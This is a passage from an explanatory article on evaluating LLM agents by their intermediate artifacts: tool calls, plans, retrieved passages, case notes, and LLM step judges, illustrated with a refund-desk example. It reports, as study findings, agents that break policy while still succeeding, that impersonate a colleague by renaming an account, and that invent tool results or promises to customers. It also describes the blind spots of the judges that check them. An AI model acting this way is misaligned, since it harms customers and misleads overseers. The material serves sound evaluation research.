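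The judge's flags seem mostly right, since Cao and colleagues read all 131 corrupt successes in the airline domain and confirmed about 95% of them. But that check can't reveal violations the judge missed, and the judge, GPT-5, also evaluated its own runs. The totals also mix serious and minor faults, because a misstated rule counts as much as a forbidden refund. About 35% of GPT-5's violations in the airline domain were actions that broke policy.

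Lucky successes appear to be less common in programming. *AgentLens* (2026) classified 10.7% of passing runs on 47 tasks as "lucky passes", in which the agent's code passed the tests despite a weak process, such as trying changes until something worked. The share ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% across eight models.

### Whether a judge can infer the route from the reply

A good LLM judge might be expected to notice from the reply that something went wrong. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, tested this on a simulated refund desk much like the shop's. (This is Hadi Mohammadi, not the lead author of the survey cited earlier.)

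A scripted agent that is correct by design verifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the policy, and confirms eligibility. It then either pays the refund or passes the case to a person, and replies to the customer. Mohammadi made 300 faulty runs, 50 for each of six faults, by editing one step of a correct run, called the *clean parent*, and replaying the tool calls. The judges scored all 300 faulty runs and 100 clean runs, which included the parents of 251 of the faulty runs.

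The 14-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5 was used as two separate judges. One was given only the request and the final reply. The other, the step judge, was given the whole trace and instructed to check every step. A program that applied eight fixed rules served as a comparison. The table shows the share of faulty runs that each of the three flagged. The *paired difference*, in brackets, is that share minus the share of the faulty runs' clean parents that were flagged, in percentage points.

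| Fault | Does the reply change? | Reply-only judge | Step judge | Code rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looked up the order again instead of the policy | No | 34% (0) | 100% (+100) | 0% (0) |
| Requested the policy for an invented product | No | 34% (0) | 100% (+100) | 100% (+100) |
| Paid without the eligibility check | No | 74% (0) | 100% (+100) | 100% (+100) |
| Paid an unauthorised amount | No | 76% (0) | 100% (+100) | 100% (+100) |
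| Stopped before acting | Yes | 100% (+66) | 96% (+96) | 100% (+100) |
| Added an invented promise to the reply | Yes | 50% (+16) | 18% (+18) | 0% (0) |
| *None (clean runs)* | | 33% | 0% | 0% |

The reply-only judge flagged 74% of the runs with a missing eligibility check, but it flagged the clean runs they were derived from just as often, so it was not detecting the fault. It could not have, because for four of the faults, including this one, the request and the reply are identical to the clean run's. The 74% comes from its tendency to flag certain kinds of request. Among clean runs, it flagged 13 of 17 full-price refunds and none of the 50 in which the item was too old, non-refundable or someone else's.

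The zero was therefore certain in advance. The useful finding is that a judge can appear to detect many more faults than it does, even when the faults are sorted by whether the customer still got the right refund or referral. The reply-only judge flagged 84% of the faults that spoiled this outcome and 45% of those that didn't, but these rates were only 39 and 5 points higher than on the paired unaltered versions. A team that plants faults to test its judge should also run the judge on the unaltered versions.

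In a second experiment, Mohammadi varied the judge's input and instructions. On faults that leave the reply unchanged, a judge told to check each step but given only the reply still detected nothing. A judge given every step but told to assess only the reply reached a paired difference of 69 points, compared with 100 for the full step judge. The judge needs the trace to detect these faults, and instructions to check each step improve detection.

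The step judge was poor at checking the agent's reply to the customer. Of four invented promises, it caught one, a 10-euro apology voucher, all eight times, but it caught the other three only once in 42 runs. In one run, the agent told the customer it had cancelled a subscription that appears nowhere in the trace, and the judge passed the run with 92% confidence. The shop needs a separate check of the reply even if a judge reads the whole trace.

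The perfect scores on planted faults probably overstate the step judge's accuracy. When Qwen2.5 ran the desk itself for 60 requests, the program found 13 faulty runs, all of which had stopped too early. The step judge flagged 6 of the 13 and 4 of the other 47. The reply-only judge flagged 11 of the 13 and 18 of the other 47. The step judge therefore raised fewer false alarms but also found fewer faults. The program can't detect two of the six faults, so some of the 47 may also have been faulty.

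The step judge flagged none of the 100 clean runs, but that result is consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of live runs were faulty, almost half the judge's flags would be wrong. A smaller model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, was useless as a judge because it flagged 397 of the 400 runs. Stronger judges may well do better than either, but no judge can detect a fault that does not appear in its input.

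### What needs repair

An outcome score also gives developers little help in deciding what to fix, because it is the same whatever caused the failures. Intermediate artifacts can help if they differ by cause and if different causes need different repairs. Suppose that in 60 of the shop's 100 failed runs the agent retrieved the withdrawn 30-day policy, and in the other 40 it passed a wrong amount to the payment tool. The first group needs a better search index, and the second needs a change to how the agent fills in the payment call. The score would be 90% even if 40 runs had the first problem and 60 had the second.

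*EvoProbe* (Guo, Xie et al., 2026) evaluates eight models on 48 cybersecurity tasks. In each task, an agent has to find and exploit a weakness in a test system to obtain a hidden string, and a program scores its progress in four phases. GPT-5.6-Terra had the best outcome score and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the worst, yet both scored 91.67% in the first phase, gathering information. In the third phase, exploiting the weakness, they scored 76.66% and 27.05% respectively. The weaker agent therefore has more to gain from work on the later phases than on information gathering.

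The study also compared rankings by outcome score and by trajectory score. The outcome score is the average task score over three runs. For the trajectory score, LLM judges rated one run per task on reasoning, use of information, tool use, choice of path and error recovery.

| Model | Outcome score (0–10) | Rank | Trajectory score (0–100) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 7.74 | 1 | 82.97 | 1 |
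| GPT-5.5 | 7.44 | 2 | 79.90 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 | 6.36 | 3 | 67.92 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 6.10 | 4 | 71.49 | 3 |
| Qwen-3.7-Plus | 5.28 | 5 | 61.66 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Preview | 4.97 | 6 | 65.00 | 5 |
| Claude-Sonnet-5 | 4.81 | 7 | 58.75 | 7 |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.6 | 4.23 | 8 | 56.46 | 8 |

Two pairs of adjacent models swap places and the other four models keep their ranks, giving a rank correlation of 0.95. The swaps are weak evidence of a real difference, because the judges rated only each model's best run on a task, while the outcome score averages all three runs. The choice of runs alone doesn't explain why GPT-5.6-Luna overtook DeepSeek-V4-Flash, since Luna's selected runs solved fewer tasks (54% against 63%). A preference for GPT models among the judges could explain it, because three of the eight judges were GPT models and the weighting favoured judges that had solved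 the task well themselves.

A team choosing between these models would lose little by using the outcome score alone. EvoProbe's two scores should rise together, because good reasoning and good use of tools help an agent solve a task. Cao and colleagues found a larger reversal because they scored whether agents followed policies, such as a refund policy. Following a policy often doesn't help an agent finish a task, so a model can be good at finishing tasks and bad at following policies, or the reverse.

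Guo and colleagues used their diagnoses to write 18 new tasks aimed at the weaknesses they had found. Three models had an average outcome score of 3.59 on these tasks, compared with 4.07 for the same models on 18 earlier tasks. This suggests that the diagnoses can help write harder tests. The study didn't try to use the diagnoses to repair an agent.

### Artifacts that outlive the run

An agent can finish one job correctly and leave an error behind for the next. This happens when it stores a wrong artifact, the checks on the first run don't cover that artifact, and a later run uses it without checking it. For example, the agent might refund the kettle to the gift card and correctly tell the customer so, but write "refunded to credit card" in the case note. The payment and the reply both pass their checks. The next day the customer asks where her money is, and the agent reads the note and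 tells her to watch her credit card statement. The error came from the first run, so someone who examined only the second would see an agent that had relied on its own records.

The evidence for this argument is thinner than for the others. The survey *LLM-Based Data Science Agents* (Rahman, Bhuiyan et al., 2025) cites a finding from the DSEval benchmark that up to 27% of failures were silent damage to stored data, even when the final output was correct. For example, an agent might alter a table it should have left intact. *LLM agents security duality* (2026) describes how flawed artifacts affect later decisions through stored context. Neither source shows how often the damage reaches a later run. The argument also doesn't apply to an agent that stores nothing between runs.

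### Stopping harm before the last step

If an agent makes a wrong payment, a check on the final result comes too late to prevent it. An earlier check can prevent it if the error is visible before the payment and a person or program acts on the warning in time. The case for early checks is strongest when the harm is hard to undo, such as when the money has gone to someone who won't return it.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) looked for such errors in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The typical error occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of runs, the trace contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. In one example from a simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for information. Instead, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody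 else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. A rule against changing user accounts would have stopped the agent at its first mistake.

An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 31% of the failed runs, but no response removed the error. Returning the agent to an earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs, mostly because the fault was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again. The shop will therefore benefit more from a gate that blocks a payment and gives the reason, like the one in *LedgerAgent*, than from a warning in a log.

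These figures don't show how well an early check would work, because Wang and colleagues studied only failed runs. Successful runs may also contain plenty of contrary evidence, and a check that reacted to all of it would interrupt them. The annotations also came from an LLM, which read each run once.

### How errors compound

People often support early checks with a simple calculation. If a run has ten steps and each succeeds 95% of the time, all ten succeed in 0.95 to the power of 10, or about 60%, of runs. In general, if each step has accuracy p, the number of steps H at which an agent's success rate falls to s is

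H = ln(s) / ln(p).

At 95% accuracy per step, an agent's success rate falls to one half at 13.5 steps. At 99%, it falls to one half at 69 steps, so a small gain in accuracy makes much longer tasks possible. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) makes this point under the stated assumptions that errors are independent, accuracy is constant, and the agent never repairs a mistake. Its experiments show, however, that accuracy changes over a long task and that models may correct themselves.

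In the 2,518 runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, agents still solved the task in 30.5% of those with a mistake. If the ten-step agent recovered from mistakes that often, its success rate would be 72% instead of 60%.

Errors also come in clusters. In the same runs, a step was 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong after a wrong step as after a correct one. Suppose the ratio is 12 and the agent gets 95% of steps right on average. A step then fails about 3% of the time after a correct step and 39% after a wrong one. About 71% of ten-step runs will contain no error, compared with 60% if errors were independent, and the remaining runs will have more errors on average. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, also concludes that long runs tend to end either well or very badly, and treats the assumption that errors compound independently as a useful starting point rather than an established law.

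The shop shouldn't multiply its step scores to forecast a success rate. The clustering of errors is some reason to check early steps, since catching the first error may prevent several more. But the clustering is only a correlation, and a hard task can produce several wrong steps in a row even if none causes the next.

### Several valid routes

Grading an agent's steps can penalize good work, so Anthropic prefers to grade results. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* gives similar advice for complex tasks. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, failed a τ²-bench task after finding a loophole in the airline policy that got the customer a better result than the test's designers had planned.

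At Mohammadi's refund desk, an extra rule that required the scripted agent's exact sequence of steps caught all 50 runs that had looked up the order instead of the policy, and it raised no false alarms on the clean scripted runs. But when Qwen2.5 ran the desk, the rule flagged 27 of the 47 runs that the other rules had passed. Most of the 27 had handed a case to a person more than once, and 17 had done so without checking eligibility.

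The objection holds against checks for a fixed sequence of steps, but not against checks for required steps. A step is required if skipping it would be wrong even when everything turned out well, like the identity check in Anthropic's refund example. The rule also has to state when the step is required. If the rule is "every run must check eligibility", those 17 runs fail even though they paid nobody. Under "no payment without a passed eligibility check", they pass and the shop's 45 lucky runs still fail. Writing a plan is optional, so the shop can record whether a run wrote one without failing the runs that didn't.

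Whether an agent can skip a required step is sometimes debatable. An agent might read the 45-day policy, see that the parcel arrived 38 days ago and issue the refund without calling the eligibility tool. If the tool only compares dates, the agent has done the same check itself, but if the tool also looks for earlier refunds or fraud, the agent has missed something important. The shop has to know what a required step is for before it can write a fair check.

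### Thresholds, totals and cost

Xia and colleagues report three practical difficulties with intermediate scores. A meaningful threshold for a narrow test is hard to set, many narrow results are hard to combine into a verdict on the whole agent, and detailed reviews that need experts are expensive.

Thresholds are easier to justify for required steps, since a single violation makes a run unsound. The shop must still decide how many unsound runs it can tolerate, which it can calculate from the harm they cause. At 5,000 requests a day, if one customer in ten is ineligible, an agent that skips the eligibility check in 5% of runs makes 25 wrong refunds a day. To limit wrong refunds to one a day, the agent must skip the check in at most 0.2% of runs. The shop can't do the same calculation for the quality of a plan or the relevance of a search result until it has measured how much they affect the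 final result. Until then, it can use these scores to compare versions but shouldn't block a release because of them.

Averaging is a poor way to combine step scores. A run that passes five of six checks scores 83%, whether the one failure was not apologizing or paying without checking eligibility. Cao and colleagues avoid this by multiplying the task result by each of the six criteria, all scored 0 or 1, so that one violation makes the total zero. The shop's 85.5% comes from the same method with a single criterion.

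With this method, the judge's mistakes also accumulate. If the judge wrongly fails 5% of good runs on each of six criteria, and the mistakes are independent, a flawless run passes all six only 74% of the time. The list of required steps should therefore be short, and code should check as many of them as possible. The shop can then report the outcome score and the share of sound runs, and keep the other step scores for diagnosis.

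The time required is a good reason not to have a model or a person read everything. On Mohammadi's workstation, the step judge took 10.4 seconds per run and the reply-only judge took 3.5. At the shop's 5,000 requests a day, the step judge would need more than 14 hours to process each day's requests. A majority vote of three step judgments took 30.2 seconds per run, which would bring the total to about 42 hours, with no measurable improvement. The code rules take almost no time, so the shop can run them on every request and use the judge on only a sample.

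### Stated reasons and actual causes

Many traces include the model's written reasoning, which may be wrong about why the agent acted, so scoring it as an explanation can mislead an evaluator. An agent can write that it is refunding the kettle because the customer is eligible when it would have refunded anyone who complained. Judges' explanations can have the same problem. The step judge missed 41 invented promises, and in at least 11 of those cases it mentioned the invented content in its explanation and accepted it. Mohammadi warns that such explanations need not reflect how a model reached its verdict.

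This is a strong objection to grading agents on their reasons, but most intermediate artifacts are not reasons. The trace records whether the agent called the eligibility tool, which arguments it used, and what the tool returned, regardless of what the agent wrote about the call. It is also useful to check a plan for missing or impossible steps, even if the plan doesn't reliably explain why the agent acted.

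Some lucky runs will still pass every step check. An agent that calls the eligibility tool and ignores the result leaves the same trace as a careful one whenever the customer qualifies. To tell them apart, the shop can rerun the kettle case with an earlier delivery date, so that the request arrives on day 46 and the tool returns "not eligible". If the agent still pays, the check did not affect its decision.

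## How intermediate artifacts are scored

An intermediate artifact's score depends on which property the evaluator checks. A sensible plan scores well for quality even if the agent ignores it, and a payment call can be correctly formatted but specify the wrong amount.

### Retrieved passages

Suppose the refund agent searches the shop's policy pages for the kettle case and gets five passages back. It needs two of the shop's current rules, the 45-day window and the rule on original payment methods. The search finds the 45-day rule, the withdrawn 30-day rule and three passages about shipping. Two standard scores are

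precision = relevant passages returned / all passages returned = 1/5

recall = relevant passages returned / all relevant passages = 1/2.

Low recall is worse than low precision here, because an agent that never sees the payment rule may send the $48 to the credit card. But a system can get perfect recall by returning everything it has stored. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) cites a test in which memory systems had a recall of 1.0 but an average precision of only 0.05 to 0.08.

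The 30-day rule is on topic, so a careless labeller would count it as relevant. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) measured the harm from outdated entries using 892 facts that had changed over time, such as which team a cyclist rides for. An ordinary similarity search ranked an outdated version first for 53% of test questions. Sorting the top two results by date raised the share of questions with the current version first from 46% to 93%, but the outdated version usually stayed in the list.

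To measure this, Murshed uses *contamination@k*, the share of queries whose top k results contain both a current and an outdated version of the fact. Two memory systems returned the same first result for all 468 test questions and differed only in the lower results, so a score for the first result alone would have rated them equal. Without dates in the text, one model that read the results was 29.5 percentage points less accurate with the contaminated lists, and another was 65.6 points less accurate. Murshed also reports how often the list contains the current version, because a system can lower its contamination by leaving that version out. Every policy passage has a version date, so the shop can check for contamination with code.

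Another score, *evidence support*, is the fraction of the reply's checkable claims that the retained evidence supports. For example, a reply might state that the request is within the 45-day window, that the shop refunded $48, and that the money will arrive within two days. If the trace supports the first two claims but doesn't mention two days, the score is 2/3. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) warns against giving full marks to an output with no checkable claims. It also warns against matching names and numbers alone, since "within 45 days" and "after 45 days" contain the same number.

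A passage may support a claim that the model didn't take from it, because the model could have guessed the claim. Evaluators can adapt the test with a changed delivery date to check for this. If the policy in the test copy allows 35 days and the agent still pays on day 38, it wasn't relying on what it retrieved.

### GroundEval and the evidence path

Flynt's GroundEval uses code to check what an agent searched for, opened and cited. A developer runs the agent once, and the software drafts a "contract" from the trace. The contract states where the agent must look, which sources it may use and how recent they may be. A person corrects the draft. From then on, the same trace and contract always produce the same score.

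GroundEval has three kinds of test question. *Silence* questions test whether the agent looked in the right places before saying that something doesn't exist. *Perspective* questions ask what a person could have known on a given date, based on the documents their role let them open. *Counterfactual* questions ask whether one event caused another, and the code accepts a causal link only if the event log connects the two events, for instance through a shared ticket number. The refund agent mostly needs the Silence check. Before it tells a customer that no refund has gone out, it must look at the payment records and not just its own case note.

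In one example from a simulated company, an agent was asked whether an employee had been involved in creating a page on a certain day. It answered no, but the page existed and the agent had never opened it. Two LLM judges scored the reply 0.90 and 0.85, while GroundEval gave the answer 0 and the evidence path 0.273. The judges saw only the question and the reply, so the contrast is less damaging to LLM judges than it looks. An ordinary answer key would also have caught the error. The trace check also shows why the agent got it wrong, and would detect the failure to check the page even if the "no" happened to be right.

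GroundEval can't assess tone or style, and it can't detect evidence that reached the model outside a recorded tool call, such as text that software had already put in the prompt. A contract drafted from one run omits any tool that run didn't use, unless the reviewer adds it. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) points out that GroundEval treats tool results as true. If the eligibility tool returns a wrong amount, the evidence path still counts as valid. Flynt tested the method on 96 questions with one agent model, so the results don't show how common these failures are in real companies.

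### Plans

A plan needs one score for its fit to the goal and another for whether the agent followed it. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) describes a judge that scores fit using only the goal, the available tools and the initial plan, so the agent's later actions and their result can't affect the score. For the refund agent, "refund, check eligibility, reply" is a bad plan even if the customer turns out to be eligible.

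A simple score for *adherence* is the share of planned steps that the agent carried out. If the plan is to check eligibility, refund and reply, and the agent only refunds and replies, its adherence is 2/3. An agent with a bad plan could still score 3/3, so high adherence is a good sign only if the plan is good. *From Plan to Action* (Hirzel and Jabbarvand, 2026) studied 21,120 runs of a programming agent under eight variations of its plan. The standard plan helped the agent solve more tasks, but a poor plan hurt its performance more than having no plan.

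An agent should sometimes abandon its plan. For example, if it planned to issue a refund but the eligibility check returns "not eligible", it must not issue the refund. A fair plan-adherence score compares the agent's actions with the latest version of its plan and does not penalize departures that a tool result justifies.

### Tool calls

Evaluators usually score four properties of tool calls. The first two formulas below follow *AI Agent Systems* (2026), and the third comes from *Cutscene Agent* (2026), a paper on an agent that produces animated scenes.

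| Property | Score | Failure on the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | Steps with the right tool / steps with a known right tool | Searches the policy pages for the price the customer paid |
| Arguments | Calls with valid and correct arguments / all calls | Sends a well-formed request to refund $84 |
| Order | 1 − violated dependencies / applicable dependencies | Pays first and checks eligibility afterwards |
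| Use of output | Statements that match the tool's result / statements based on a tool | The tool returns "processing" and the reply says the refund is complete |

The tool-choice score requires someone to label the right tool in advance, and it penalises an agent that finds another valid route. The tool-order score doesn't need these labels, because the dependencies follow from what each tool requires. At the shop, the agent must look up the customer's order before it checks eligibility, and check eligibility before it pays. An agent that pays before checking eligibility violates one of the two dependencies and scores 50%.

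Tool-call arguments need checks of both their format and their values. Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) tested AgentPex in *Willful Disobedience*. The tool extracts rules from an agent's instructions and has LLM judges check each trace against them. On 424 simulated customer-service runs, three models averaged 98 to 99 out of 100 for using only argument values that appeared in the conversation, but 64 to 67 for following the rules on what to write to the customer. Invented argument values were therefore rare in this test, though a shop would still want to know about each one that reached the payment tool.

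The fourth property is easy to overlook. According to *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), common benchmarks give an agent that invents a tool result the same score as one that honestly reports a failed call, if both end with an incorrect answer. An agent can also trust a tool too much. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models plausible but wrong tool results. On average, the models adopted 68.0% of the wrong web search results and more than a third of the wrong results from each of the other two tools. Some did so despite stating the correct answer in their reasoning. An agent that copies $84 from a faulty tool gets full marks for matching the tool's result, so the shop should also plant such an error in its test copy and check whether the agent compares the amount with the order.

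Another check tests whether the agent should have changed the database at all. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* compares whether each task called for a change with whether one occurred. Of 120 simulated runs labelled by people, 11 contained a forbidden change. The standard LLM judge passed at least 10 of them, while the code check caught all 11. The code check was certain to catch them because the definition of a forbidden change included the condition it tests, so the real finding is the judge's failure. A stronger judge still passed 6. When it was also given the policy, it caught all 11 but rejected most of the correct runs.

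The code check is crude. People judged the decision to change the database or leave it alone wrong in 53 of the 120 runs, and the code rejected only 24 of those. It can't distinguish a $48 refund from an $84 one. It also requires information about whether a change is due, which at the shop depends on the customer. A live version would have to get this from the eligibility tool, then flag any refund issued without a positive result from the tool and any refund not issued despite one.

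### Memory and case notes

A stored note should be consistent with other records, traceable to its source and still current. Code can check consistency, for example by comparing the payment method in a case note with the one in the payment record. It can check traceability if every entry in the note points to the message or tool result it came from.

It is harder to check whether a note is current, because news can overtake a note without mentioning it. Suppose the case note records that the refund is on the gift card, and the next day the customer writes that she threw the card away with the packaging. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, built 400 scenarios of this kind and tested each with three questions. For the kettle case, they might be:

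- a direct question: can the customer still spend the refund with her gift card?
- a question with a false premise: since she has the card, how should she use it?
- a task with no hint: write to her about what happens next.

The best model tested in May 2026 answered 55.2% of the questions correctly. Many systems retrieved the new information but failed to act on it, so a good retrieval score doesn't show that an agent's memory works. The scenarios were written to be difficult, so the 55.2% figure is weak evidence of how often ordinary notes mislead an agent.

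### Work products that later steps build on

Longer tasks produce evidence summaries, criteria and plans that people or agents revise for months. In *Intermediate Artifacts as First-Class Citizens*, Rosen and Rosen (2026) argue that a system should keep these as versioned records, each listing what it was built from and whether it is active, superseded or historical. The May 2026 paper is a proposal with no experiments, and both authors are affiliated with the company ThruWire.

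The main example is a memo on whether to expand telehealth. Summaries of the evidence feed a table of claims, the claims feed a set of decision criteria, and the criteria shape a rollout plan, a recommendation and finally the memo. A new rule then requires the first year to be budget neutral. If someone edited only the memo, the old criteria and plan would remain, and the next revision would build on them. In the proposed system, a new version of the criteria replaces the old one, and the system rebuilds the plan, the recommendation and the memo. The evidence and the claims stay the same because they don't depend on the budget.

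Rosen and Rosen list nine criteria for judging whether stored work is in good order.

| Criterion | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Final claims are traceable | A recommendation in the memo has no source in the claims or criteria |
| The system knows which version is current | Two sets of criteria are both active |
| New versions replace the right old ones | Later steps still read a claims table that someone has corrected |
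| Unaffected work stays unchanged | The budget rule causes a rewrite of the analysis of access to care |
| The system detects stale work | The memo is new, but the old rollout plan still looks current |
| People can correct errors at their source | The only way to fix a false assumption in the evidence is to rewrite the memo |
| Useful partial work survives | A good rollout plan is lost because no one stored it separately |
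| Criteria and procedures survive | A decision rule exists only as a sentence in the memo |
| There are enough places to intervene | Every revision has to start from the memo |

A team can test several of these by making a known change and comparing the set of artifacts that the system revised, R, with the set it should have revised, G:

precision = |R ∩ G| / |R|, recall = |R ∩ G| / |G|.

After the budget change, G contains the criteria, plan, recommendation and memo. If the system revises the criteria, plan, memo and claims but not the recommendation, both scores are 3/4. The last few criteria are harder to score because they describe the system's design rather than what happened in a run.

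A refund agent doesn't need the full scheme, and Rosen and Rosen accept that short tasks may not benefit from it. But it is easy to adopt one part, recording in each case note which version of the policy the agent applied. On the day the 45-day rule takes effect, the shop can then list the open cases that the agent decided under the 30-day rule.

### Goal-Plan-Action: one judge for each property

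Many of these properties need an LLM judge, and a team can ask one judge about all of them or use several specialised ones. Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, a study from Snowflake and Stanford, favour several. Their Goal-Plan-Action framework sorts an agent's errors by which of the three parts don't fit together:

- **Goal and action:** *goal fulfilment*, whether the actions satisfied the user
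- **Goal and plan:** *plan quality*, and *tool selection* for each planned step
- **Plan and action:** *plan adherence*, and *tool calling*, which covers arguments, preconditions and the reading of results
- **All three:** *logical consistency* with earlier steps and instructions, and *execution efficiency*

Experts labelled 281 errors in 59 traces of a research agent. Together, the specialised judges found 267 of them (95%) and cited the right step for 241 (86%). A single general judge found at most 154 (55%) and cited the right step for at most 138 (49%). Giving the general judge a description of how the agent worked barely helped it find more errors, so the specialised judges' advantage probably comes from dividing up the task.

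Those figures leave out false alarms, which varied widely between judges. About 88% of the tool-calling judge's flags matched a labelled error, but only 37% of the plan-quality judge's did. There were just 14 labelled planning errors, so that 37% works out to 10 correct flags out of 27. Jia and colleagues found that some of the unmatched flags were real errors the experts had missed, so the true precision is higher by an unknown amount.

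The 95% figure also depends on who decides whether a judge found an error. Human reviewers credited one version of the tool-calling judge with finding 96.9% of the errors in its category, while a stricter automatic grader credited it with 78.6%. On 17 traces from Snowflake's own data agent, one of the two judges the team used agreed with people on 13 traces and the other on 15. A team could reasonably let the tool-calling judge file reports automatically, but a person should read the plan-quality judge's flags first.

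### How well models label single steps

*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test of step judges. Two annotators labelled each of 8,509 steps in 1,000 runs, on tasks that ranged from web research to customer service. A step gets +1 if it is correct and makes progress, 0 if it is reasonable but achieves little, and −1 if it is wrong or harmful. After an error, every step that depends on it also gets −1 until the agent corrects the mistake. Annotators agreed on 89.1% of steps.

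Of the 20 models tested as judges, Gemini 3 Flash in thinking mode did best, matching the human label on 81.6% of steps. It identified the first error correctly, or correctly found none, in 65.8% of runs. Based on the published counts, a judge that labelled every step "correct" would match the human label on about 63% of steps, and several of the smaller models did worse than that. The best model came close to the consistency of new human annotators, who agreed with the original labels on 84% of steps when they labelled 100 of the runs without the model-written suggestions that the original annotators had seen. Stronger models have come out since, so current judges may well do better.

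The judges leaned towards +1 and had the most trouble with neutral steps, which should score 0. If the refund agent looks up the same order twice, the second lookup is probably a 0, but a judge may count it as progress and give it +1.

Fan and colleagues also found that the share of correct steps can make a weak agent look better than it is. The smallest of the five agents that produced the runs, Qwen3-4B, had the lowest success rate but a relatively high share of correct steps, because it tended to give up early on hard tasks. Suppose one refund agent looks up the order, retrieves the right policy and then wrongly tells the customer it can't help. Two of its three steps are correct, or 67%. Another looks up the order, retrieves the 30-day policy, which is the wrong one, then plans a refusal, replies and writes a case note. Only one of its five steps is correct, or 20%, because the last three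 depend on the wrong policy. Both agents made one original mistake and failed the customer. To avoid rewarding the agent that stopped early, the shop should count required steps that never happened as failures and show the step score next to the outcome score.

### One judge call for a whole trace

Using several judges to score each run is slow and expensive. *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (Phan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes LiteTrajEval, a Huawei system that makes only one judge call per run. Beforehand, a language model reads past tool outputs and writes rules for recognising warnings and errors. For each new trace, ordinary code applies the rules, removes repeated text and shortens the rest to a fixed 50,000 characters, keeping more from the suspicious steps. The judge then scores the run and lists the steps that may have caused a failure.

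On 73 failed runs, the team compared it with AgentRx, which makes several calls per run. Both used GPT-5-mini. In the table, a match means that the system named a step within three steps of a human-labelled failure. This counts only the runs the system flagged.

| | LiteTrajEval | AgentRx |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | $0.42 | $2.46 |
| Total time | 31 minutes | 4 hours 27 minutes |
| Failed runs flagged, general tasks | 43 of 44 | 43 of 44 |
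| Failed runs flagged, retail tasks | 26 of 29 | 25 of 29 |
| Labelled failures matched, general tasks | 64 of 77 | 35 of 77 |
| Labelled failures matched, retail tasks | 23 of 28 | 16 of 27 |

The saving is clear, but the gain in accuracy is less certain. A system that names more steps has more chances of a match, and in the one case that Phan and colleagues show in detail, LiteTrajEval named three steps and AgentRx one. Every run in the test had failed, so a judge that flagged every run would have scored 100% on detection, and the results can't be used to estimate how many good runs LiteTrajEval would flag in live use. Huawei already uses it on an agent that investigates cloud outages, but can assess it there only by informal inspection because no one has labelled the steps.

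The test shows that the judge is needed. The rules alone flagged only 9 of the 29 failed retail runs, because most of the failures left no error message.

At these prices, the shop would pay about $28 a day to score all 5,000 refund requests with LiteTrajEval and about $170 with AgentRx. AgentPex, which makes about nine calls per trace, would cost about $95, based on the average cost Sharma and colleagues measured on different runs. Even if the shop can afford to score every run, it still needs human labels to correct the judge's flag rate.

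### Gates and diagnostic scores

*Agent Seer* (2026) scores whether a tool call was needed, which tool the agent chose, the order of calls and the arguments. It averages these four scores for each turn, then averages the turn scores. If the refund agent sends $48 to a stranger's card in one turn of a ten-turn conversation but does everything else perfectly, that turn scores 75% and the conversation 97.5%, even if the turn's argument score is zero. Weighting the scores helps only a little, because enough good scores elsewhere can always offset the bad one.

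A *gate* prevents this by setting a condition that a run must meet before its other scores count. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) includes a manufacturing task in which the agent writes instructions for a cutting machine. If the cutter would collide with something, the score is zero, however closely the finished part matches the design.

Sharma and colleagues use a softer version, which caps the weighted average at the lowest critical score:

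final score = min(lowest critical score, weighted average of all scores).

Suppose the refund agent pays a refund without checking eligibility. It scores 0 on the eligibility check, a critical item with a weight of 3, and 100 on all the other items, whose weights add up to 9. The weighted average is 75, but the final score is 0 because the agent scored 0 on a critical item.

The choice of gates matters more than the formula. In one of Sharma and colleagues' airline runs, the agent cancelled the right bookings but made four mildly chatty remarks. Rules on what the agent writes counted as critical, so the remarks capped the run's score at 85. Of 58 fully successful runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 48 broke at least one rule, and the most common violation across all its runs was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. With a gate for every rule, the score would mostly measure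 message formatting. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of an agent that computes the right values but gets zero because it saved them in "result.csv" instead of "results.csv". The shop should gate only breaches that good work elsewhere could not excuse, such as paying an ineligible customer.

GroundEval's penalty for using forbidden sources is too weak to act as a gate. The score is multiplied by (1 − v)², where v is the share of tool calls that are violations. A run with one forbidden call in twenty keeps about 90% of its score.

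Combined scores can also count one mistake several times. If the agent invents an amount, it may fail the argument check, depart from its plan and leave the wrong final record. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge this problem in AgentPex. Counting the runs that breach a gate avoids this repeated counting, because each run counts only once, however many symptoms a mistake produces.

A release report for the refund agent might look like this, with invented figures.

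| | Current version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final result | 90.0% | 91.5% |
| Runs that breach a gate | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Correct result and no breach | 89.8% | 90.0% |
| *Diagnosis:* recall of policy passages | 91% | 96% |
| *Diagnosis:* plan adherence | 88% | 90% |

The new version is better on every line except the breach rate. The share of runs with a correct result and no breach has also risen, because better retrieval fixed more runs than the breaches spoiled. But at 5,000 requests a day, daily breaches would rise from 20 to 95. The breach rate therefore needs its own limit, which should block this release. Developers can then see from the diagnostic scores that retrieval has improved and is worth keeping.

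### Which checks work offline, online or both

Most of these checks work both offline and online, but the online versions usually lack an answer key, and a team can safely plant faults only offline.

| Check | Offline | Online |
|---|---|---|
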